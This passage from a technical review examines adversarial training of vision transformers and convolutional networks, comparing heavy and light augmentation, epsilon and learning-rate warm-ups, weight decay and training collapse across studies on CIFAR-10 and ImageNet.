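A third explanation is that robust overfitting comes from sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Such solutions often do worse on new data. Wu and colleagues perturbed both the weights and the images during training, which produced flatter minima and, according to Gowal and colleagues, 56.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues argued that weight averaging also flattens the minimum. But averaged networks still overfitted under pad-and-crop, so if sharpness is the cause, averaging alone doesn't flatten the minimum enough. These remedies also change other things, so their success doesn't establish that sharpness causes robust overfitting.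 Sharpness might instead be a symptom of fitting the training set too closely.

All three accounts are compatible with a simpler one, that 50,000 images are too few for the task. In the comparison by Rice and colleagues, extra data was the only remedy that clearly raised peak robust accuracy, and diverse augmentation partly substitutes for it. But more data seems to delay overfitting more than prevent it, since Gowal and colleagues still lost 1.43 points when they doubled the longest useful schedule. The relevance of the extra data also matters. When Gowal and colleagues expanded their pool of extra images from 500,000 to a million, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 59.12% to 58.89%, perhaps because the added images resembled CIFAR-10 less.

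### Which findings rest on CIFAR alone

The comparisons of early stopping with Cutout and MixUp, Pang and colleagues' tests of label smoothing and weight decay, and Gowal and colleagues' tests of schedule length and RandAugment all used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels. Li and Spratling's hardness and diversity experiments used 32×32 images too. The late decline in robust accuracy has wider support, since Rice and colleagues also saw it on SVHN and ImageNet. CutMix with weight averaging was tested beyond CIFAR-10 as well. It added 1.75 points on CIFAR-100, 2.00 on TinyImageNet and 0.49 on SVHN, where a pasted patch can bring in a second house number. TinyImageNet, with its 64×64 images, is still far from full ImageNet.

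The standard crop alone makes CIFAR and ImageNet hard to compare. On CIFAR, pad-and-crop has 81 possible positions, and flipping doubles that to 162 possible versions of each image, so a 200-epoch run must repeat some of them. ImageNet's random resized crop has far more possible outcomes, so exact repeats are rare even in 300 epochs. By Li and Spratling's measure, light augmentation on ImageNet already provides much of the spatial diversity that CIFAR training lacked, so there is less for heavy augmentation to correct.

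Training also differs between CIFAR and ImageNet. With ten attack steps, the 400-epoch runs by Rebuffi and colleagues took 4,400 passes per image, nearly five times as many as the longest ImageNet runs by Singh and colleagues. The CIFAR networks were convolutional and trained with stochastic gradient descent, while the ImageNet transformers use AdamW. In their only test of AdamW, which used a step-wise schedule and a low learning rate, Pang and colleagues got 42.39% robust accuracy, compared with 48.51% for stochastic gradient descent. Settings that worked for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 may therefore not work for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

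## 2021 to 2022: the first adversarially trained vision transformers and the augmentation warm-up

Vision transformers needed heavy augmentation to do well in ordinary training on ImageNet, so early attempts to train them adversarially kept it. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) set out to compare transformers and convolutional networks fairly. Earlier researchers who found transformers more robust had compared ResNet-50 with the much larger ViT-B and had trained the two differently. Bai and colleagues instead paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which is similar in size, and trained both for 100 epochs. After ordinary training, ResNet-50 had 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S had 76.8%. Both fell to 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so comparing their robustness at the usual radius required adversarial training.

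Bai and colleagues trained each network with its own recipe. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no heavy augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, a cosine schedule, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. The DeiT-S recipe was already milder than the canonical one, because they had dropped Random Erasing and two other regularisers to suit the shorter schedule. For adversarial training they added a one-step PGD attack at 4/255, for a total of 200 passes per image.

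### The collapse of DeiT-S and the augmentation warm-up

ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but DeiT-S collapsed, reaching only about 4% robust accuracy against five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues blamed over-regularisation, saying that heavy augmentation and the attack together made the training images too hard for DeiT-S to learn.

Bai and colleagues' remedy was to phase in the augmentation. RandAugment's magnitude, which sets how far each operation goes (such as the angle of a rotation), starts at 1, where it barely alters the image, and rises to 9 over the first ten epochs. The other 90 epochs use augmentation at full strength. They describe no matching change to the attack, so the network apparently faces perturbations of up to 4/255 from the start. They give magnitudes only for RandAugment and don't specify how MixUp and CutMix changed during the warm-up.

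With this schedule DeiT-S reached 43.95% against five-step PGD and 35.50% under AutoAttack. ResNet-50 had only 26.41% under AutoAttack until Bai and colleagues replaced its activation function, ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that DeiT-S uses. That raised it to 35.51%. (The figure of 35.53% in one table by Debenedetti and colleagues seems to be a slip, since they give 35.51% elsewhere.)

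| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S, augmentation warm-up | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S, SGD, no heavy augmentation | 59.9% | 31.9% | not reported |

The last row is the only run in which Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S adversarially without heavy augmentation. Training was stable, but robust accuracy was 8.4 points lower than with the warm-up. Augmentation may not explain the whole gap, because the run also replaced AdamW with SGD and the cosine learning-rate schedule with sudden drops. Bai and colleagues blamed both the lack of heavy augmentation, which they argued makes a transformer overfit, and SGD, which they argued suits transformers badly because the gradients in the attention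 layers vary greatly in size. AdamW compensates for this by scaling each weight's step separately. The light recipe later took DeiT-S to 37.90% using AdamW without heavy augmentation, so the optimiser probably accounts for much of the gap.

The transformer settings also failed on ResNet-50. Training collapsed with AdamW, and heavy augmentation made it very unstable and caused some runs to collapse completely. The two networks in the final comparison therefore match in size, number of epochs, attack and activation function, but not in optimiser or augmentation.

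The near-exact tie comes from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On the 5,000 RobustBench images, Singh and colleagues report 36.56% for the transformer and 35.54% for ResNet-50. They also tested both networks on perturbations limited by Euclidean size instead of the change to each pixel, which neither network was trained against. The transformer scored 41.40% and ResNet-50 scored 18.16%, so their similar robustness does not extend to these attacks.

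### What a collapsed run looks like

In the clearest cases, the network gives the same answer for every image. Debenedetti and colleagues had a ConvNeXt-T finish at 0.08% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, about what guessing achieves with 1,000 classes. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, saw the equivalent on CIFAR-10, where some runs of both ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at exactly 10.00% clean and robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a constant answer is right 10% of the time, and perturbing the image can't change it.

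The failed DeiT-S run is harder to classify. Its robust accuracy of 4% is about forty times what guessing would give, so the network had learned something. Bai and colleagues do not report its clean accuracy. If that was high, the network may have overfitted to the one-step attack, which also leaves a network with very little robustness to PGD. Their remedy worked by making the images easier, which supports their diagnosis but does not prove it.

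A network can get stuck early in adversarial training. If it ignores the image and assigns equal probability to all 1,000 classes, its cross-entropy loss is ln 1000, or about 6.9, and the attack can't increase it. To reduce the loss, the network has to use features of the image, but the attack may be able to reverse the first ones it learns easily. If so, the network becomes confidently wrong, its loss rises above 6.9, and the weight updates push it back towards ignoring the image. Heavy augmentation makes this worse because it hides the features that would have been reliable. Once the network has learned some robust features, it can reduce the loss even under attack, and harder images are less likely to stall training.

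Mo and colleagues also found that when they trained a ViT adversarially, its gradients exploded at the very beginning. SGD takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a few enormous gradients can move the weights far from any useful setting. Gradient clipping scales a gradient down whenever its overall length exceeds a limit, here 1. With clipping, runs that had ended at 10% reached 48.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ViT-B and 47.26% for DeiT-S. Clipping helped Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, much less, raising its accuracy from 44.90% to 45.28%, and had almost no effect on two ResNets. All these networks had started from weights trained on unaltered ImageNet images, so clean initialisation alone didn't prevent the early instability.

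The same mechanism can't fully explain the collapse of DeiT-S under AdamW, because AdamW limits the effect of large gradients by dividing each step by the recent gradient size. In experiments by Mo and colleagues, Swin-B still collapsed to 10% on both datasets when AdamW started at its full learning rate and kept it until late in training. It trained successfully with a cyclic schedule, which normally starts at a low learning rate. ViT-B didn't collapse under either schedule.

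### A longer learning-rate warm-up as an alternative

That pattern fits a later explanation for the DeiT-S collapse. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S under the canonical recipe, with heavy augmentation at full strength from the first epoch and no warm-up of ε. The run did not collapse and reached 66.30% clean and 32.70% robust accuracy. They suggested that it succeeded because they had raised the learning rate to its peak over 10 epochs instead of 5. A slower increase keeps the steps smaller early in training, when the network has few robust features and its gradients are least reliable.

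This is only a hypothesis. Debenedetti and colleagues did not report runs that differed only in warm-up length, and they used their own implementation, so another difference in code or settings could be responsible. The result does show that heavy augmentation need not make DeiT-S collapse, and their recipe even included Random Erasing, which Bai and colleagues had removed. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that a 300-epoch schedule helped a large ViT-B cope with heavy augmentation because it allowed a gentler learning-rate warm-up. However, a slow warm-up isn't always enough, since the ConvNeXt-T that finished at 0.08% came from the same study as the successful DeiT-S.

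Avoiding collapse didn't guarantee good robust accuracy. On the RobustBench images, DeiT-S had 36.56% robust accuracy with the augmentation warm-up and 32.70% without it. Starting with easier images may improve the final network as well as stabilise training, or the extra Random Erasing may have lowered the accuracy of the network trained without the warm-up. Nobody had yet varied the two warm-ups separately. The light recipe reached 37.90% on these images, 1.3 points more than the augmentation warm-up. Using the published 35.50% for the augmentation warm-up would give a larger lead of 2.4 points.

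### Mo and colleagues' recipe on small datasets

Bai and colleagues changed the training recipe mainly to get a fair comparison. Mo and colleagues studied the recipe itself, testing its parts mostly on ViT-B and Swin-B. They used an attack radius of 8/255 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with roughly a hundredth of ImageNet's images. Their standard run started from a network trained on ImageNet and lasted 40 epochs with ten attack steps, or 440 passes per image. It used SGD, random crops and flips, and a learning rate of 0.1 until epoch 36.

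Initialisation made a large difference. When ViT-B started from random weights on CIFAR-10, it underfitted, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on its own training images. Starting from ImageNet weights raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Weights from ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million images, did slightly worse than ImageNet weights. Both sets of weights were trained on over a million images outside CIFAR-10, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of a good starting point from the benefit of more data. In adversarial training on ImageNet itself, a model can start from weights trained on the same images without adversarial examples, which adds no data.

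Mo and colleagues found that ViT-B became more robust on CIFAR-10 with MixUp, CutMix or both, and less robust with RandAugment, which they considered too difficult. Swin-B behaved similarly on Imagenette. They judged this from learning curves under 20-step PGD. All their later standard runs used MixUp and CutMix, so their separate experiments also allow a comparison under AutoAttack.

| Network | CIFAR-10, crops and flips | CIFAR-10, plus MixUp and CutMix | Imagenette, crops and flips | Imagenette, plus MixUp and CutMix |
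|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 47.26% | 47.40% | 60.20% | 63.40% |
| ViT-B | 48.33% | 49.06% | 64.20% | 67.00% |
| Swin-B | 45.28% | 46.89% | 74.00% | 74.60% |

All six differences favour the added augmentation, but most are small. Sampling error is about one point on CIFAR-10 and about four points on Imagenette, where every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which implies a test set of 500 images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.7 points for DeiT-S, 2.4 for ViT-B and 0.4 for Swin-B. The gains came without weight averaging, which CutMix had needed to help Wide ResNets in the CIFAR experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues. RandAugment's poor results, however, match what Gowal and colleagues had found for a Wide ResNet.

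Mo and colleagues also preferred SGD to AdamW, whereas Bai and colleagues preferred AdamW. When the learning rate dropped in steps, ViT-B reached 49.06% on CIFAR-10 with SGD and 46.76% with AdamW. With a cyclic schedule, it reached 48.91% with SGD and 46.16% with AdamW. Both findings may be right, because Mo and colleagues used pretrained networks and gradient clipping, while the DeiT-S that did badly with SGD was trained on ImageNet from scratch.

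Mo and colleagues eased the early phase of training by weakening the attack instead of the augmentation. One of their two methods erases the perturbation on randomly chosen patches before each attack step. At first it does this on nearly all patches, so the attack achieves little more than a single small step, and the share then falls to zero over the first 5 to 20 epochs. The other method randomly ignores some attention layers when computing the attack's gradient, and fades out in the same way. Together they raised ViT-B from 49.06% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10. They helped far more with ConViT-S, a transformer whose attention layers start out behaving like convolutions. Ordinary training had gone badly for it, and the two methods raised it from 30.60% to 48.85%. That large a gain suggests that a bad start can leave a network much less robust without making it collapse.

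Mo and colleagues then doubled the schedule to 80 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 78. Neither ViT-B nor Swin-B became more robust, and the longer run may have done some harm. They concluded that longer training was unnecessary, a claim that Singh and colleagues later disputed on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues ran this test with only crops and flips, before they adopted MixUp and CutMix, so it doesn't show whether harder augmentation would have made the extra epochs useful.

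Mo and colleagues' own comparison of architectures shows that small datasets are a poor guide here. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 beat the similarly sized Swin-Ti by 49.02% to 43.98%, but on Imagenette, which has larger images, Swin-Ti won by 71.80% to 61.00%. They also trained on full ImageNet, at 4/255 with five attack steps, but for only ten epochs. Their two methods for weakening the early attack raised ViT-B from 28.81% to 34.62% and Swin-B from 37.91% to 38.61%. They did not vary augmentation, initialisation or schedule length in these runs, so their advice on all three is based on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

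## 2022: the light recipe for vision transformers

Bai and colleagues had got DeiT-S to train adversarially by phasing in heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues asked whether adversarial training needed heavy augmentation at all. XCiT-S12 has a published clean accuracy of 82.0% in ordinary training, compared with 76.0% for ResNet-50. But when Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 adversarially with the canonical recipe, it reached only 28.70% robust accuracy, well below the 35.51% of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50. That ResNet-50 had trained without heavy augmentation, so the gap could have come from the recipe rather than the network.

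A full search for a better recipe on ImageNet would have taken an estimated 2,632 hours on Google's TPU processors. The search instead used 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, a radius of 4/255, and XCiT-N12, a network of 3 million parameters (XCiT-S12 has 26 million). It measured robust accuracy with only the first attack in AutoAttack, the cross-entropy form of APGD. This gives somewhat higher figures than the full ensemble. For example, one of the paper's larger networks scored 47.58% against this attack and 45.24% against all four. The 100 classes have 5,000 validation images, so sampling error is about 1.4 points.

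### All sixteen combinations of heavy augmentation

Debenedetti and colleagues tested every on/off combination of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing on top of light augmentation. Each cell below gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| | No other method | Random Erasing | RandAugment | RandAugment and Random Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 39.22% (66.78%) | 39.22% (67.28%) | 37.64% (65.34%) | 37.62% (64.76%) |
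| MixUp | 38.56% (61.04%) | 38.26% (60.46%) | 36.74% (57.16%) | 35.70% (55.64%) |
| MixUp and CutMix | 38.18% (62.04%) | 37.20% (59.80%) | 36.06% (57.60%) | 35.38% (55.96%) |
| CutMix | 36.30% (61.62%) | 35.74% (61.70%) | 32.92% (56.64%) | 32.40% (55.64%) |

(A shorter version of the table in the paper gives 56.64% clean accuracy for all four methods together, probably a slip, since that is the figure for CutMix with RandAugment.)

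No combination beat light augmentation on robust accuracy, and only Random Erasing matched it. Using all four methods lowered robust accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 10.8 points. RandAugment reduced robust accuracy in all eight pairs of runs that differ only in its use, by an average of 2.3 points. Random Erasing reduced it by 0.5 points on average and never improved it.

Without MixUp, CutMix did more harm than any other augmentation, lowering robust accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 0.6 points when MixUp was on. The two worst runs both used CutMix and RandAugment without MixUp, and scored about three points lower than the run with every augmentation. MixUp probably reduced the harm because it halved the use of CutMix. Debenedetti and colleagues built on timm, a library of image models, which by default applies either MixUp or CutMix to each batch when both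 are on.

On CIFAR, Rebuffi and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with CutMix well ahead of MixUp. But their CutMix gains depended on weight averaging, which the light recipe doesn't use, and they tuned the strength of each method. The sixteen runs here only switch methods on and off at the strengths used for DeiT. At those strengths, MixUp and CutMix hurt a very small network, but the runs don't test whether gentler versions would help it or whether the same versions would also hurt a larger one. The large loss of clean accuracy suggests that XCiT-N12 couldn't fit the heavily augmented images.

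Each combination was run only once, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. Later tests of weight decay included a second run with light augmentation and the same weight decay of 0.05, which scored 39.30% robust and 67.16% clean accuracy. These results are close to the 39.22% and 66.78% in the table, so the larger differences are unlikely to come from run-to-run variation.

### ε warm-up and weight decay

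XCiT-N12 did not collapse under the canonical recipe, but it struggled in the first few epochs. Debenedetti and colleagues responded by making the attack easier at the start. With an ε warm-up of T epochs, the radius at epoch t is

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

With a full radius of 4/255 and a ten-epoch warm-up, the attack can change each pixel value by up to 2/255 at epoch 5 and up to 4/255 from epoch 10 on. The network can learn some useful features before the attack is strong enough to reverse them.

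Robust accuracy rose from 30.48% without a warm-up to 32.86% with five epochs of warm-up, 33.84% with ten and 34.88% with 20, then fell to 34.54% with 30. Clean accuracy rose more, from 48.46% without a warm-up to 56.10% with 20 epochs. Pang and colleagues had seen almost no benefit from a warm-up with ResNets on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that it helps networks with few built-in assumptions about images, because such networks have more to learn at the start.

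The size of the gain is less certain than these figures imply. The run without a warm-up has exactly the same scores as XCiT-N12 in the paper's architecture comparison. Unlike the paper's other experiments, that comparison repeated each batch three times with different augmentation. If both tables report the same run, some of the apparent gain from the first five epochs of warm-up may have another cause. The warm-up tests also seem to have used heavy augmentation, since the 20-epoch result of 34.88% is close to the 35.38% for all four methods. If so, they measured the benefit of an easier attack on images that were already hard. The paper does not report a comparison with and without ε warm-up under light augmentation, even though the final recipe combines the two.

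Weight decay came last, with light augmentation in place. Debenedetti and colleagues tried seven values.

| Weight decay | Robust accuracy (APGD) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.02% | 66.44% |
| 0.001 | 39.04% | 66.40% |
| 0.01 | 38.66% | 66.28% |
| 0.05 | 39.30% | 67.16% |
| 0.1 | 39.92% | 67.28% |
| 0.5 | 42.02% | 68.78% |
| 1.0 | 40.88% | 67.68% |

Removing weight decay had little effect, but raising it tenfold from the standard 0.05 added 2.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.6 points of clean accuracy. "A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers" suggests that stronger weight decay supplies some of the regularisation lost by dropping heavy augmentation. This is plausible, but testing it would require raising weight decay while keeping heavy augmentation, to see whether the gain disappears.

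### The full recipe

The light recipe differs from the canonical one in three settings.

| Setting | Canonical recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Random resized crop, flip and colour jitter, plus MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing | Random resized crop, flip and colour jitter |
| Perturbation radius | 4/255 from the start | Rises linearly to 4/255 over 10 epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.5 |

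Debenedetti and colleagues keep everything else the same when they compare heavy and light augmentation. Training lasts 110 epochs, with one step of FGSM and a batch size of 512. The learning rate peaks at 0.0005 after ten epochs, just as ε reaches its full value, and the schedule includes ten epochs of cool-down. They keep the checkpoint with the highest FGSM accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the results for both kinds of augmentation.

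Mo and colleagues, working mostly with small datasets in the same year, had concluded that adversarial training of vision transformers needs both pre-training and stochastic gradient descent. The light recipe used neither on ImageNet, where its networks started from random weights.

Debenedetti and colleagues had to guess some settings when they moved from 100 classes to 1,000. They shortened the ε warm-up from 20 epochs to ten because each epoch now had ten times as many images. The warm-up still covered about five times as many images as in the best run on 100 classes. They also argued that if light augmentation was enough on the small dataset, where overfitting is a greater risk, the full dataset should need no more. That reasoning holds if the network stays the same, but they also moved to a network nearly nine times as large, which might have benefited from more augmentation.

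Weight decay raises a similar problem, because AdamW applies it at every step and, at the same batch size, the full dataset has ten times as many steps per epoch as the 100-class subset. At the peak learning rate, a weight decay of 0.5 multiplies the weights by 0.99975 at each step. Over the roughly 2,500 steps of a full ImageNet epoch, this would shrink a weight by about 46% if gradient updates did not offset it. A weight decay of 0.05 would shrink it by about 6%, as would 0.5 over an epoch of the subset. It was therefore far from obvious that 0.5 would remain a good choice on the full dataset.

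### XCiT-S12 on the full dataset

To check, Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on all of ImageNet, changing one setting at a time and measuring with the full AutoAttack.

| XCiT-S12 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| With ε warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% | +0.66 |
| And light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% | +9.42 |
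| And weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% | +3.00 |

The whole recipe added 13.08 points. (The paper also gives the gain as 12.42 points, measured from the run that already used ε warm-up.) Removing heavy augmentation added 9.42 points, which is nearly three quarters of the total and far more than sampling error could produce. This is the study's strongest evidence against heavy augmentation, because the two runs compared differ only in augmentation. The ε warm-up added 0.66 points, which could easily be noise.

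The three gains depend on the order of the steps. Stronger weight decay might have helped more, less or not at all with heavy augmentation still on, and the ε warm-up might matter more or less without it. Separating the effects fully would have taken eight runs, one for each combination of the three settings. The paper also did not repeat the sixteen augmentation combinations at this scale and tested only Random Erasing separately, so the 9.42 points reflect the combined effect of the four heavy methods. Adding Random Erasing to the finished recipe lowered robust accuracy to 40.60%, though it had made no difference to XCiT-N12 when used alone.

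XCiT-S12 reached 41.78% robust accuracy, overtaking the leading ImageNet entry on RobustBench, a widened ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues that had 38.14% and 2.6 times as many parameters. Debenedetti and colleagues also checked that uninformative gradients hadn't inflated the score by weakening the attack. Robust accuracy fell smoothly to about zero as they raised the test radius to 16/255. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, didn't fool the model on any image that had survived the other three attacks.

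The search on 100 classes had predicted the direction of all three changes, but the smaller dataset was unreliable for other choices. Under the canonical recipe, XCiT-S12 beat DeiT-S by 54.80% to 33.32% on 100 classes but lost by 28.70% to 32.70% on full ImageNet. The repeated batches in the 100-class comparison may explain part of the reversal.

### Other architectures

Debenedetti and colleagues then compared the two recipes on three more networks of similar size.

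| Network | Clean accuracy, canonical | Clean accuracy, light | Robust accuracy, canonical | Robust accuracy, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 71.68% | 72.34% | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | 66.30% | 66.80% | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 65.88% | 66.16% | 34.08% | 34.72% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% (collapsed) | 71.64% | 0.08% (collapsed) | 44.44% |

The light recipe did better in every comparison, but for DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T, the two runs differ in weight decay and ε schedule as well as augmentation. The 5.2-point gain for DeiT-S therefore can't be credited to augmentation alone. If weight decay helped DeiT-S as much as it helped XCiT-S12, augmentation would account for only about two points.

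The PoolFormer experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of augmentation. The model collapsed with a weight decay of 0.5, so Debenedetti and colleagues kept 0.05 in both runs and changed only the augmentation and the ε schedule. The gain was 0.64 points, which is within sampling error, whereas the same two changes had added about ten points to XCiT-S12. Heavy augmentation can evidently hurt one small network badly and another hardly at all, and the study does not explain why.

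ConvNeXt-T had the best result of the four networks but the least informative comparison. With heavy augmentation it collapsed both with and without an ε warm-up, so its success depended on light augmentation, stronger weight decay or both. The 44-point gap doesn't measure the harm done by heavy augmentation, because a collapsed run can't show how robust the network would have been if training had succeeded. Singh and colleagues later found that small changes to the architecture, especially to the first layers that turn the image into patches, have a large effect on robustness. The four networks have different first layers, so their results may reflect those layers as much as the recipe.

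### Larger networks and longer schedules

Robust accuracy kept rising with model size under the light recipe. XCiT-M12 (46 million parameters) reached 45.24% and XCiT-L12 (104 million) reached 47.60%, though XCiT-L12 needed two attack steps instead of one. On 64 TPUv4 cores, training took 19.5 hours for XCiT-S12, 33 for XCiT-M12 and 39 for XCiT-L12.

These runs show that large networks can do well with light augmentation, but not that heavy augmentation would have been worse, because Debenedetti and colleagues did not train either network with the canonical recipe. All the direct comparisons in the study used networks with 3 million or 22 to 29 million parameters, so the advice to avoid heavy augmentation had no direct support for networks the size of ViT-B.

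Debenedetti and colleagues also did not vary the number of epochs. The closest evidence came from EasyRobust, a software library in which Mao and colleagues had released several ImageNet networks at about the same time. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, who learned the settings by email, those networks had all trained for 300 epochs. The best two for their size, Swin-S and Swin-B, used light augmentation with one extra form of noise and reached 46.76% and 47.42% robust accuracy. XCiT-L12 matched them in 110 epochs. The architectures and other parts of the recipe differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the additional epochs. However, light augmentation could produce strong results on both long and short schedules.

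### Other perturbations and other datasets

The light recipe also did better when Debenedetti and colleagues trained against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) rather than the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Such attacks can concentrate a large change on a few pixels. The limit was 3.0 with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, about half the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255. Switching from the canonical recipe to the light one raised XCiT-S12 from 29.38% to 39.94%, DeiT-S from 31.10% to 36.20% and PoolFormer from 32.10% to 36.04%. ConvNeXt-T again collapsed under the canonical recipe and reached 41.44% under the light one. PoolFormer's gain of nearly four points is a reason not to conclude from its ℓ∞ result that the recipe makes no difference to it.

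The benefit of ε warm-up was clearer at 8/255 than at 4/255, where the gain was small. At 8/255, XCiT-S12 failed to train with the canonical recipe until warm-up was added. With the full light recipe and two attack steps, it reached 25.00% robust accuracy, compared with 19.72% for a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues.

They adversarially fine-tuned these 8/255 networks for 20 epochs on each of four smaller datasets. Starting from the light-recipe network instead of the canonical one added 5.5 points of robust accuracy on Oxford Flowers (47.91% against 42.42%), 2.9 on Caltech-101, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also improved on all four. The canonical network had also been trained with an ε warm-up, so the recipes differed here only in augmentation and weight decay.

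For CIFAR they made the augmentation even lighter by removing colour jitter and cropping less aggressively, because the ImageNet crop would often have left very few pixels of a 32×32 image. An XCiT-S12 trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 300 epochs reached only 39.49% robust accuracy. With ImageNet pre-training it reached 56.14%, consistent with Mo and colleagues' view that pre-training is valuable for small datasets. Even XCiT-L12 reached 57.58%, below the 60.07% that Rebuffi and colleagues had obtained from a Wide ResNet using CutMix, weight averaging and no ImageNet data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues describe a long period in which Wide ResNets dominated small datasets.

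Some work still uses simple augmentation for transformers on small datasets. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method based on the statistics of the weights, trains ViT-B and DeiT-S adversarially on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with only random crops and flips. But it starts from ImageNet weights and uses SGD with a weight decay of 0.0001, so it shares little else with the light recipe and doesn't test it.

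### Does adversarial training already regularise enough?

Debenedetti and colleagues give two explanations for why heavy augmentation does harm. The simpler one is that adversarial training is itself a strong regulariser. The network must correctly classify every image within the radius, which takes much more capacity than classifying only the original. Heavy augmentation makes it do this for distorted and blended images too, and the capacity used on those may not improve accuracy on ordinary images.

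Heavy augmentation lowered both the clean and robust accuracy of XCiT-N12, as one would expect if the network were too small for the task. But for the larger XCiT-S12, replacing heavy augmentation with light raised robust accuracy by 9.42 points, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 71.98% to 71.70%. If XCiT-S12 had simply been too small for the heavily augmented images, its clean accuracy should have suffered as well.

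The effect of weight decay also fits this account poorly. If the attack already supplied all the regularisation XCiT-S12 needed, a tenfold increase in weight decay should have lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy by three points. Heavy augmentation may instead be the wrong kind of regularisation, since it makes individual images harder to recognise. Strong weight decay limits what the network can learn without doing this. Comparing accuracy on the training images under the two recipes would help settle whether heavy augmentation causes underfitting, but the published training curves cover only the light recipe.

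### Are the training attacks too weak under heavy augmentation?

The other explanation is that the attack used in training was too weak. A single gradient step produces a nearly worst-case perturbation for some networks and a weak one for others. A network trained on weak perturbations can keep its clean accuracy and still fail against AutoAttack. XCiT-S12 showed this pattern under heavy augmentation.

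To measure this, Debenedetti and colleagues defined the effectiveness of a k-step attack as

$$d_k = \frac{L(\theta,\,x+\delta_k,\,y) - L(\theta,\,x+\delta_O,\,y)}{L(\theta,\,x+\delta_O,\,y)}$$

where δₖ is the perturbation found by k steps of PGD and δ_O is the one found by 200 steps, which stands in for the true worst case. They chose 200 because the loss had stopped rising by about 100 steps in their trials, and 20 random starts on the same image all ended at similar losses. A value of 0 means that the short attack did as well as the long one, and a more negative value means that it did worse.

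Suppose the 200-step attack raises the loss on a photograph to 2.0 for each of two networks. On the first network, a single step reaches 1.9, so d₁ = (1.9 − 2.0)/2.0 = −0.05. On the second, it reaches only 1.2, so d₁ = (1.2 − 2.0)/2.0 = −0.40. Single-step training would then reach only 60% of the second network's worst-case loss on that image, and the network would be trained against a much weaker attack than the one used in testing.

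They computed the ratio on all 50,000 validation images at intervals during training, using attacks of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. The one-step attack was more effective against XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T under the light recipe than against ResNet-50. It was least effective against an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation, a weight decay of 0.05 and an ε warm-up. The light recipe's XCiT-S12 had higher clean and robust accuracy than the heavily augmented one, so the attack was not more effective against it simply because it was a poorer network.

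The ratio has a weakness as a way to compare networks, because it ignores the loss before any attack. If a network's loss on the clean image is 1.8 and the worst case is 2.0, an attack that does nothing scores −0.10. When the initial loss is low, an attack must raise it much more to reach the worst case. Training on mixed labels usually makes predictions less confident, which raises the loss on clean images and should push the ratio towards zero. The canonical recipe's ratio was nonetheless far from zero, so this weakness probably doesn't explain the finding.

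A more serious gap is that the two XCiT-S12 networks differed in weight decay as well as augmentation, so either could have made the attacks weaker. The measurements also used ordinary validation images with a single correct label, whereas attacks during heavily augmented training have to work on blended images. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Strong training attacks may produce a robust network, but a robust network may also have a smoother loss, which makes a one-step attack nearly as effective as a 200-step one. The two effects could reinforce each other during training, and a correlation between attack effectiveness and robustness can't separate them.

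A direct test would keep heavy augmentation and strengthen the attack. If weak perturbations were the main problem, a second attack step should recover much of the lost robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues did not report such a run at 4/255, which would have required 330 passes per image instead of 220.

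## 2022 to 2023: heavy augmentation made to work on ImageNet

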